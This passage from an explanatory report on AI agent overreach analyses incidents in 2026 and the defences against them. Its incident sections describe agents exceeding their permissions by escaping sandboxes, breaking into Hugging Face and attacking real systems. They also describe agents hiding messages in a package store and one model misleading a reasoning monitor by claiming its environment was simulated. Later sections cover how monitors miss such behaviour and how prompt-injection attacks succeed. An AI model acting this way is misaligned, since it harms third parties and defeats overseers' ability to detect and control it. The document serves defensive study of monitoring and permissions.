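| No information on third-party testing | 23 |

The index has eight entries per agent on safety, evaluation and social impact. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these 240 entries (56%), and for 227 of the 1,350 entries in the whole index. If the 227 include the 135, only about 8% of the other entries lack public information. Some of this difference is expected, because the other entries include basic facts such as prices and release dates.

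Staufer and colleagues see a gap between what developers disclose about capabilities and what they disclose about safety. Their counts support this only weakly, because nine agents had capability results and at most five had internal safety results. The clearer finding is that most developers published neither kind of result for the agent as a whole. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found ample information about capabilities and applications but little about safety in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*. The inclusion criteria changed between editions, so the two do not establish a trend.

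The index leaves out tests of the underlying model alone. This is reasonable given how much the harness matters, though it may seem harsh on companies that build on GPT, Claude or Gemini, as most of those in the index do. Missing information does not prove that a developer ran no tests. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four offered substantive comments. Some of the index's counts are probably out of date because it predates the incidents of 2026 and the long reports that followed.

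### Why inventories stay incomplete

Even if every description were accurate and every developer published its tests, a list of an agent's resources would not show what it could do with them together. The agent in the sales report example could reach seven resources. With three more, it would have ten, and the number of possible combinations would be much larger:

| Resources | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
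| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |

Ten resources can be combined in 45 pairs and 120 triples, and 20 resources in 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. In general, n resources form n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. The order in which an agent uses the resources can also matter, and a single resource can have several uses. For example, OpenAI discovered that its agents had used folder names in a package store as messages.

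Most combinations of resources add no capability. For example, the log of earlier runs and the personnel folder allow nothing together that they don't allow separately. But with both the payroll token and the mailing tool, the agent could add salaries to the report and send them to 40 people. An inventory that assessed each resource separately would not show this combined capability.

Auditors can narrow the search by looking for particular kinds of ability. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) describes an attack that needs one tool to bring in outside text, another to read private data and a third to send data out. Of 1,360 MCP servers, 121 had a tool of the first kind, 149 of the second and 89 of the third. Only two had all three, so checking servers one at a time would identify only those two as able to support the whole attack. Choosing one server for each role, however, gives about 1.6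 million combinations (121 × 149 × 89). That is under 0.4% of the 418 million possible sets of three servers, but still far too many to test individually. Any one operator installs only a few servers, so most of these combinations will never occur.

In *SkillProbe*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar shortcut for skills. Their 2,500 skills form more than three million pairs, so instead of running each pair, their program labels every skill by its abilities and applies rules about which labels are risky together. They found that the high-risk skills form a single connected network. This network is weaker evidence than a working attack, because broad labels can link skills that nobody would use together. More than 90% of the popular skills also failed the audit, in which a flag from any one initial check blocks a skill.

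Large scans often leave out combinations of tools on different servers. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which describes an automated search for flaws in MCP tools, covers only chains of tools within a single server. Tools on different servers can pass information through files, web requests, prompts or credentials, which makes such chains hard to reproduce or test at scale. It can also be unclear who should fix a flaw that arises only when tools are combined. When the researchers reported one such flaw, the project responsible initially classified it as out of scope.

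## How the behaviour is detected

No inventory can list everything an agent might do with its resources, so operators also have to watch what the agent does. They can check network and account logs, scan transcripts after a run, use a monitor to read the agent's chain of thought, or use an approval classifier to allow or block each action before it runs.

### What each method observes

Suppose the agent in the sales report example logs in to the payroll service with the token it found. Each method would pick up a different trace of this:

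| Method | Trace of the payroll login | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Network and account logs | The report's machine contacts the payroll service, and the token's account logs in | A record of normal activity to compare with |
| Transcript scan | The agent opens the settings file, then sends the token to the payroll service | Complete transcripts and a reader that knows the task's scope |
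| Reasoning monitor | The agent writes that payroll will have the missing regions | Written reasoning that reflects what the agent does |
| Approval classifier | The login request, before the harness carries it out | A pause before the action and enough context to judge it |

Logs do not depend on anything the agent writes about itself. But a login to a payroll system with a valid token looks normal unless it comes from a machine that has never contacted that system before, so logs work best when an agent does something unusual.

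Transcripts show more, but reading them is expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR's team spent roughly $400,000 on model use to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. Many were millions of tokens long, and the agents' message board added about 1.2 million file fragments.

A monitor that reads an agent's chain of thought can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI compared monitors in a range of settings, and in almost every one, those that read the chain of thought did substantially better than those limited to actions and final outputs.

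An approval classifier can prevent an action, but it checks only the actions that the harness sends it. According to Anthropic, actions that an explicit rule already allows skip the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action. Codex has a similar mode called auto-review, in which a second model checks only the tool calls that require elevated permissions. OpenAI says auto-review then blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it.

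### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search for incidents, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used an AI agent for the search to save time, and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff came across another set of runs with internet access. Anthropic scanned these and found a fourth incident, from January. The first search seems to have missed it because of how the transcripts were selected, since an ordinary scan of the missing set was enough to find it.

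Anthropic then searched a much larger set of about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage made the search affordable, but Claude must still have read the 9.2 million transcripts much less thoroughly than METR read its 1,300. METR spent about $300 per transcript, and at that price the second stage would have cost nearly $3 billion. The comparison is rough because METR's transcripts were unusually long and its spending also covered the message board.

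The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about unknown ones. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still have a one in 16 chance of finding all four. Anthropic also designed the wider search after studying these incidents, so it knew what they looked like.

The first stage left about 472 million transcripts that Claude never reviewed, and checking a random sample of them would not rule out a large number of missed incidents. If staff read 3,000 and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 transcripts contained one, but there could still be some 470,000 incidents. A better check would be to plant altered copies of known incidents among ordinary transcripts and count how many the scan finds, although this measures only how well it detects incidents like the planted ones.

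The search also covered only one kind of overreach. An agent that used the payroll token inside a company's own network might leave no sign of internet access, in which case the first stage would miss it. The count also excludes less severe incidents. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is therefore neither a rate of overreach nor an upper limit on one.

### How the incidents came to light

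Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records. At OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), automatic alerts gave the first sign, and what happened next depended on how people interpreted them.

| Alert | What triggered it | What people found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, 27 June** | Scanning for open network services | ExploitGym agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems | Let the run continue |
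| **OpenAI, 5 July** | A monitoring alert after the package store failed | Someone had gained administrator control of the store | Rebuilt the store and resumed tests on 7 July |
| **OpenAI, 19 July** | Unusual account activity linked to the store | Agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym |
| **AISI, 28 July** | Data leaving through an anonymity network | An agent had proposed malicious code to a public project | Ended all runs within an hour |

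An internal team at OpenAI had noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board in late May, before the 27 June alert. In June, according to OpenAI, responders correctly traced the scanning to the agents and identified the improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Scanning a network is a normal part of a hacking exercise, which may have made the activity seem less alarming.

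Eight days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, although their responders had described it. They treated the takeover of the store mainly as a software security problem. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions and reported the flaw to the store's developer, but these steps did not address why agents had attacked the store or what the agents would do when the tests resumed.

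Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On 20 July, while following up its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. Neither company could easily have made the connection alone, because each had only part of the evidence.

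AISI responded much faster once it had an alert. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code proposal, which was much harder to mistake for part of the exercise than network scanning. OpenAI's public disclosure a week earlier may also have made it easier to believe that the agent had acted outside the exercise. But the agents' out-of-scope activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that a monitor dedicated to the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

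The oldest of Anthropic's four incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The largest gap was in tests run by outside companies, where all four incidents happened.

In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose independent checks on developers' monitoring. They distinguish failures of coverage from failures of capability. Coverage means that monitors run wherever the developer uses agents internally, and capability means that the monitors would detect serious misbehaviour if it occurred. monika_j and Hobbhahn also ask whether the monitors can be trusted, since developers often build them from their own models. Anthropic's main problem before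 July was coverage. OpenAI had enough coverage to receive an accurate alert in June, but people made the wrong decision about it.

OpenAI's reasoning monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of these severe alerts is false. Under that rule, staff would have paused the run on 27 June, because they already knew the alert was genuine.

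### Testing monitors on the recorded incidents

Both companies later tested whether their monitors would have caught the incidents. Anthropic used the transcripts of its first three:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline reasoning monitor, actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% | Rate not given; would have flagged the incident |
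| Cyber misuse classifiers, turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |

The misuse classifiers appear the most consistent but are the least informative about overreach, because they are designed to stop people from using Claude for hacking and so flagged the exercise itself. All of them triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions, so they would have prevented the incidents by blocking the whole exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the classifiers flagged many turns from before the model had reached the public internet.

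Auto mode is a better test of whether a classifier can recognise overreach, and Anthropic concludes that it would have stopped two of the three incidents. The rule that three blocks in a row bring up a dialog for the user helps explain why. If blocks fell at random at the measured rates, the dialog would appear on average after about seven actions by Mythos 5, 11 by Opus 4.7 and 3,100 by the research model. Real blocks probably cluster, which would make the last figure much lower. But these were long unattended runs, so the dialog might have gone unanswered.

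Anthropic suggests that auto mode did badly on the research model because the model's attack looked unusually like a normal exercise. The classifier's instructions also allowed intended hacking exercises. Scope is again the problem, because the same action may be acceptable against a practice machine but a serious violation against a stranger's.

Anthropic also resampled some of the runs from the point of a block to see what the agent would have done next, which a recorded transcript cannot show. Mythos 5 often made a small change, tried again and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information. The research model rarely continued its attack after a block, so even a few well-timed blocks might have stopped it. Anthropic ran only a limited number of these experiments and does not know how often Mythos 5 would eventually have succeeded.

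### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

The offline monitor reads transcripts after the fact and is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage. It missed the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious of the three, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

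By contrast, the monitor would have flagged the research model's incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. The actions alone did not make the harm clear.

OpenAI's finding that monitors work better when they see the agent's reasoning is an average over many settings, so it is compatible with both cases. The reasoning helps a monitor when the agent states what it is doing, and hurts when the agent has reasoned its way to a false conclusion about its situation. An operator could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and investigate whenever either raises a flag. That would have caught all three of these incidents, but it requires more computing and produces more false alarms.

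Anthropic built its newest monitor in response to the incidents. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that the monitor reliably catches the recorded behaviour but gives no rates. Because those cases prompted its design, catching them is only weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar ones.

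OpenAI reports similar results for its own tools. In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested, though OpenAI does not give the number of runs. The company also says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. An early alert is useful only if the team acts on it, and the breach happened two weeks after the alert on 27 June.

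### False alarms and misses

Tests on known incidents measure how much a monitor catches, but not how often it interrupts harmless work, which largely determines whether people can use it. Anthropic leaves both auto mode and its misuse classifiers out of hacking tests because they flag so much in those tests.

False alarms matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an approval classifier blocks 80% of overreaching actions and 0.5% of harmless ones (both rates are invented), and it reviews a million actions in each of two settings. In everyday work, one action in 10,000 is overreach, the upper limit Anthropic gave for Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions. In a difficult hacking exercise, one action in 100 is overreach.

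| | Everyday work | Hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions | 100 | 10,000 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 80 | 8,000 |
| Overreaching actions missed | 20 | 2,000 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 5,000 | 4,950 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.6% | 62% |

The classifier is equally accurate in both settings, but in everyday work about 98% of its blocks are mistakes. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may start approving everything.

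How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens after the block. In everyday work, this classifier would block about one in every 200 harmless actions. That is a minor nuisance if the agent can try another way, as in auto mode. If every block ended the task, as with Anthropic's new monitor, a harmless task of 200 actions would have a 63% chance of ending early. To keep that chance below 1%, the classifier could block no more than about one harmless action in 20,000. Developers can therefore use a more sensitive classifier when a block only redirects the agent.

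Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because an operator can check a sample of blocked actions for false alarms, but missed actions are never flagged. In March 2026, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how much its monitoring of internal coding agents missed in real traffic. Small test sets add to the uncertainty. Anthropic had 52 real overeager actions for testing auto mode. Five misses in a set of that size would suggest a miss rate of about 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 21%.

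Human reviewers also make errors. By spring 2026, Anthropic's automated reviews were flagging faulty training environments faster than staff could deal with them. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers increasingly combine these methods. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes to check a model's internal activity for warning signs. The next three are a model that reviews transcripts, an agent that investigates and a further automated investigation. The order suggests that, as in Anthropic's search, checks that use little compute run on everything, and those that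 use more run only on what the first checks flag. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current internal traffic. In August, OpenAI reported that it was extending its reasoning monitors to reinforcement learning and to evaluations of its frontier models.

Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It has also put a version of its blocking classifier into high-risk training environments. A model in training could learn to evade the classifier instead of avoiding the behaviour, so Anthropic modified that version to avoid rewarding evasion.

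Reasoning monitors may be becoming less dependable. OpenAI's earlier comparison found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce how well monitors could read a model's reasoning. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the GPT-6 Astra model card as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Giving monitors the whole transcript, including the model's actions and their results, did not make up for the harder-to-interpret reasoning, and these monitors still did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Activation probes and network logs are more valuable as checks on models like Astra because they do not rely on that reasoning.

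## Permission designs

Monitors look for misuse of access that an agent already has. An operator can also give the agent less access to begin with.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists least privilege among eight principles for computers that many people share. The main reason it gives is that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is useful even when nobody is attacking.

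Three of the other principles apply to agents. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks something legitimate and draws a complaint, while a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object, including after a person's authority has changed. "Least common mechanism" means having users share as few mechanisms as possible, because each shared one is a potential path for information between them, and OpenAI's package store became such a path.

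The second classic idea comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an accident on a commercial time-sharing system in about 1977. A compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, had permission to write in its own folder so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler had permission to write there, so it overwrote the billing records.

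According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. It needed its own authority to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but the operating system accepted a request if either was sufficient. Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and grants access to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no ticket for that file to give.

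An agent with its user's full credentials has a similar problem. The user needs access for every part of her job, and the agent receives all of it for one task. If the agent in the sales report example opens the personnel folder, the file server allows it because the user's account has permission, and the request doesn't indicate that the agent's task is to repair a sales report. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) present *Agentao*, a system for running agents under explicit permissions. They describe the confused deputy as a model using a legitimate capability for an unintended "principal or purpose". A principal is the user or service on whose behalf a program acts. Because the description includes purpose, it also covers overreach, where nobody has tricked the agent.

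The payroll token fits less well, because the user never gave the agent that authority. The token is a kind of ticket that the payroll service accepts from anyone who presents it. A capability operating system keeps its tickets where programs cannot read them as text, but anyone who opens the settings file can copy the token.

### How a task-scoped permission works

A task-scoped permission allows an agent to do particular things for one task and then expires. For the sales report, it could work like this:

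1. The harness asks the company's authorisation service for permission to read the list of salespeople in the sales database and to write the region file.
2. The service grants whatever the company's rules allow and asks the operator about the rest. The agent cannot approve its own request.
3. The service issues a credential that names the agent, the task, the two resources and the permitted action on each, and expires after two hours.
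4. The database and the file server check this credential on every request.
5. The service cancels the credential early if the operator closes the task.

Where a permission check is placed strongly affects whether an agent can get around it. Suppose an operator wants to stop an agent from mailing a report to a subscriber list, so she has the harness block the mailing tool. The agent finds an old script that passes messages straight to the mail server and runs it through the shell. The harness allows this because it treats the script like any other shell command. If the mail server itself required a credential the agent lacked for sending to the list, both the script and the mailing tool would fail.

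| Route to the 40 subscribers | Harness blocks the mailing tool | Mail server checks the agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Mailing tool | Refused | Refused |
| Old script | Sent | Refused |
| New program that the agent writes | Sent | Refused |
| Old script with a colleague's valid credential | Sent | Sent |

The last row shows why credentials should also be short-lived. If a company's staff leave ten credentials a month in scripts and settings files, and the credentials never expire, an agent could find 600 usable ones after five years. If each credential lasts eight hours, an average of about 0.1 are usable at any moment (10 × 8/730, with 730 hours in a month). A short lifetime would have made the old payroll token useless. It protects less against an agent that reads credentials from running programs, as Claude Mythos Preview did, because those credentials are current.

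### Progent's privilege rules

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks permissions when the agent calls a tool. Each permission is a rule that names a tool and the argument values it may take. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools, so a language model proposes additional rules. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the Slack rule to allow messages only to that user. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to follow it, but no rule allows it to send email.

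Planted text could also fool the model that writes the rules, so Progent checks each change it proposes. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a logic solver determines whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of updates needed approval.

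Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, while agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. A simpler defence on AgentDojo removed whole tools that the task did not seem to need. It stopped fewer attacks and made agents less useful than Progent did, because it could not allow a tool for one recipient and refuse it for another.

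Shi and colleagues built Progent to defend against prompt injection, and their tests do not measure overreach. Its rules still apply when no attacker is present, because they do not depend on why the agent made a call. If the payroll service were a separate tool and no rule allowed it, Progent would refuse the call. But the model that updates the rules receives the same error messages as the agent, and it might also identify payroll data as useful. It would then propose expanding the agent's permissions, and a careless approver would accept.

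The AgentDojo runs also allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task. That is a reasonable defense against attackers who want to send data or money somewhere, but reading too much was the most common violation in the Authorization Drift Benchmark. A shell is even harder to restrict, because a permitted command may start a program that does almost anything.

### CaMeL's labels

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, controls where information may go after an agent has obtained it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The second, which has no tools, reads documents and messages and returns particular values, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each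 tool call, a policy for that tool checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

Labels on data can prevent harmful combinations of actions that separate permissions would allow. Suppose an agent is allowed to use both payroll data and a mailing tool. If the salaries carry a label that restricts them to the personnel department, a policy can block the agent from mailing them to a report's 40 subscribers, even after the agent has copied them into the report.

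CaMeL is also a defense against prompt injection. Without an attacker, its main benefit comes from setting the plan early. The planning model has not seen the settings file, so it cannot plan to use a token found there. But it also cannot fully plan a repair before anyone knows what is broken. And if it plans to use payroll data based on the request alone, only a policy on the payroll tool would stop it.

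Tallam and Miller (2025), who work at a security company, report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks under its strict default policy. They estimate that the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and that checking ten emails could take more than ten seconds at the GPT-4 speeds they cite. Each tool also needs its own policy, so an organisation with hundreds of tools may end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

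CaMeLoT, an extension, avoids some wasted work by checking the plan before any tool runs. One sample rule forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval from the incident response team. If a plan could break this rule, the checker returns the offending sequence of steps, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The checker treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

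### GrantBox's test of real privileges

GrantBox measures what agents do with powerful tools when no permission system restricts them. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, 2026) connected agents to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools, including ones for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data. They planted malicious instructions while the agents worked on harmless requests.

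The attacks succeeded in 84.8% of cases on average across four models. The rate was 90.6% when agents chose each step as they went and 79.1% when they planned first. However, attacks on DeepSeek-v3 succeeded slightly more often with planning (87.8% against 85.8%).

Every scored run included an attack, so these rates indicate how much a permission system might have to contain, but not how often agents overreach without an attack. GrantBox could also help measure that, because each of its 100 harmless requests comes with a list of the tools it should need, 5.67 on average. Running the requests without an attack and counting calls to unlisted tools would give a first estimate, though some of those calls would be legitimate alternatives.

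### ARGUS and its obligations

ARGUS addresses a problem closer to overreach, in which the agent's instructions and tools are all genuine. Ma and colleagues designed it after finding that agents often skip a protective step when a service fails. A fixed procedure, such as calling a particular scanner before uploading a file, is of little use once that scanner is down, because the agent will look for another way to finish the task.

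ARGUS attaches the requirement to the effect instead. Before a file leaves the system, there must be evidence that something has scanned its current contents and that the user has authorised this upload. The agent may use any suitable scanner and any order of steps that meets these conditions. For an action a in state s, the unmet obligations are

U = { o ∈ O(P, a, s) : o is not valid given E and s }

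P is a contract written by the people who run the system, O(P, a, s) is the set of obligations it attaches to the action, and E is the evidence collected so far. ARGUS allows the action only if U is empty.

Each piece of evidence applies to a specific resource in a specific state. If the scanner fails after the user has authorised an upload, the authorisation still counts and only the scan is missing. If the agent then edits the file, the earlier evidence no longer applies. A backup counts only if it contains the original file, so copying the file after changing it does not meet the requirement, even though the agent has called the same two tools.

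An agent can also submit a recovery plan, which ARGUS tests on copies of the files. A plan that passes can still be refused, because ARGUS checks the obligations again immediately before each real action.

Ma and colleagues tested four models on 12 tasks, with the protective service either working or failing. They compared no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with guidance on how to recover safely. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 864 runs. The 288 runs without enforcement had 97 losses of protection, while the 576 runs scheduled with it had none.

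The designers ran this test themselves, on tasks they had written, and they point out that a correctly placed gate should produce zero losses. The number of tasks agents completed is therefore more informative. When the service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. Guidance also helped DeepSeek Flash. Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks without enforcement, but only 7 with the protection intact. The rehearsals probably contributed little, since ARGUS accepted only 23 plans in the whole experiment.

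A second test used scripted steps instead of a language model to examine what happens when authority changes between approval and action. One version of ARGUS relied on the initial authorisation and allowed all 112 operations whose authority was out of date. The other version checked again at the moment of action and refused all 112. This strongly supports complete mediation, although the cases were local simulations.

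ARGUS protects only the operations registered with it. An operator who does not know about the payroll token is unlikely to write an obligation for using it, so ARGUS would need to be combined with a rule that refuses everything unlisted.

### The cost in usefulness

Restricting an agent can make it worse at its job. Cao and colleagues saw a severe case when they ran four models in a planner–executor harness. The table compares this harness with ordinary tool calling. The last column is the share of runs without a violation multiplied by the success rate among those runs.

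| Model | Runs with a violation | Success among clean runs | Clean successes, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 61% → 8% | 94% → 23% | 37% → 21% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43% → 26% | 93% → 42% | 53% → 31% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 39% → 7% | 70% → 19% | 43% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% → 21% | 39% → 24% | 34% → 19% |

Violations fell in three of the four models, but clean successes fell in all four. The agents were mainly finishing less work, so an operator who looked only at violations would wrongly conclude that the harness had made most of them much better at respecting boundaries.

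The harness did not enforce any permissions, so this is evidence about rigid planning more than about narrow access. Progent preserved usefulness much better, though many AgentDojo tasks have goals clear enough for a model to write suitable rules in advance. ARGUS's results suggest that part of the loss of usefulness depends on what happens after a refusal, since agents completed more work when they learned how to continue safely.

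Permissions for exploratory work are harder to set in advance. Li asks how researchers should specify the scope of a task when they don't yet know where it will lead. Models cannot reliably predict the necessary permissions either, as the AuthBench results showed. An agent can start with narrow permissions and request more as it learns what the task involves, but somebody has to decide whether to grant them.

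### Approval by habit and faulty policies

People who receive too many permission requests tend to approve them without reading them. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own environment might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible or external actions would need stronger approval. Progent reduces the number of requests by asking only about changes that would expand the agent's permissions.

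Progent reduced successful attacks to 0% with manual approval, but its developers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Requests from an overreaching agent may be harder to judge than requests that result from an attack. A request to send money to an unknown account looks wrong, but payroll data really would help the agent complete the sales report. A narrower request to read the regions of 12 named employees until five o'clock would be easier to assess than a request for payroll access, and less harmful if the operator approved it too quickly.

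Policies can also be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. It also warns that hostile text in tool results could cause a policy update to loosen the restrictions. Progent's solver can detect when an update does this, but not when the first policy was too broad. An organisation can guard against this by adding fixed rules that no model-written policy can override.

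Permissions may also widen over time. Users report refusals that stop their work but rarely notice permissions they do not need, so most corrections will probably add access. Operators could offset this by withdrawing permissions that have been unused for some time. Parkinson and colleagues mention Ajar, a test that measures how much privilege a defence leaves open. It could help operators find excess permissions.

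### Identity and standards

A service can enforce a task-scoped permission only if it can identify the calling agent and its task. Existing security standards mostly deal with accounts and machines. Li cites guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that divides a supercomputer into zones for access, management, computing and storage. Other designs add single sign-on and time-limited roles. These controls don't ordinarily record the task.

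Standards for connecting agents, such as MCP and the Agent Client Protocol for communication between code editors and programming agents, leave much the same gap. Jin and colleagues argue that such protocols do not specify who authorises an action, what limits apply to it or how to record the decision. MCP servers can attach hints about a tool's effects, but Parkinson and colleagues found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use these hints.

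In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) propose Omega, a system that gives agents a stronger form of identity. Omega computes an agent's identity from cryptographic fingerprints of the components that shape its behaviour, including its program, model and tools. The user submits a policy with each task, and software outside the agent's sandbox enforces it. That software also keeps a tamper-evident record linking each action to the agent, its input and the policy in force. An investigator could use this record to distinguish the agent's actions from its user's, which is difficult when both share an account.

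Omega is designed mainly to protect agents and their data from a compromised cloud provider. A verified identity shows that nobody has altered the agent, but an unaltered agent can still overreach, so the policy has to set the limits. Li leaves open whether the agent's software, the job scheduler, the file system or a separate monitor should enforce a task's policy, especially at sites that cannot modify all four. If only the agent's software enforces it, the policy has the same weakness as the blocked mailing tool, because a script started from the shell may bypass the check.

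## Containment designs

Containment restricts which services an agent's requests can reach, whereas a permission check determines whether a service accepts a request that reaches it. Containment therefore limits an agent regardless of what it decides or which credentials it has found. In the sales report example, the operator could run the agent on a separate machine with a copy of the report's folder and a network connection only to the sales database. The agent could still read the payroll token in the settings file, but it could not contact the payroll service to use it.

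OpenAI, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Hugging Face announced containment changes after the incidents of 2026, mostly in response to specific failures.

### Virtual machines

Many sandboxes are containers, which hide other programs and files from the agent but share the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in that kernel could let a program inside the container take over the host. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so a program that takes over that kernel must still escape the virtual machine to reach the host. The Stack describes OpenAI's use of microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines, to give each sandbox its own kernel.

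On 9 July, two of OpenAI's ExploitGym agents independently gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code from models to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with restricted access to the host and its surroundings. Anthropic has moved its own high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation and asks unreleased models to try to break out, so staff can fix the weaknesses they find.

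AISI's agents ran in virtual machines and used the internet access that AISI had given them, so stronger virtual machines would not have prevented the incident.

### Outbound traffic

Fail-safe defaults also apply to networks, which can refuse every connection that no rule allows. The faulty exercises at Irregular had an unintended open connection. These exercises affected Anthropic's models, and OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target.

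Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April, before it knew of the incidents. It also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use sandboxes with no internet access. These sandboxes may connect only to the interface through which the harness calls the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation.

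AISI is adding fine-grained network controls, which its other evaluations already had, to the simulated networks it uses for hacking tests. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. A fine-grained control might let an agent download a tool from a website but stop it from creating an account or posting there. This is harder to enforce than a complete block because the control has to distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones to the same site.

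### Shared services

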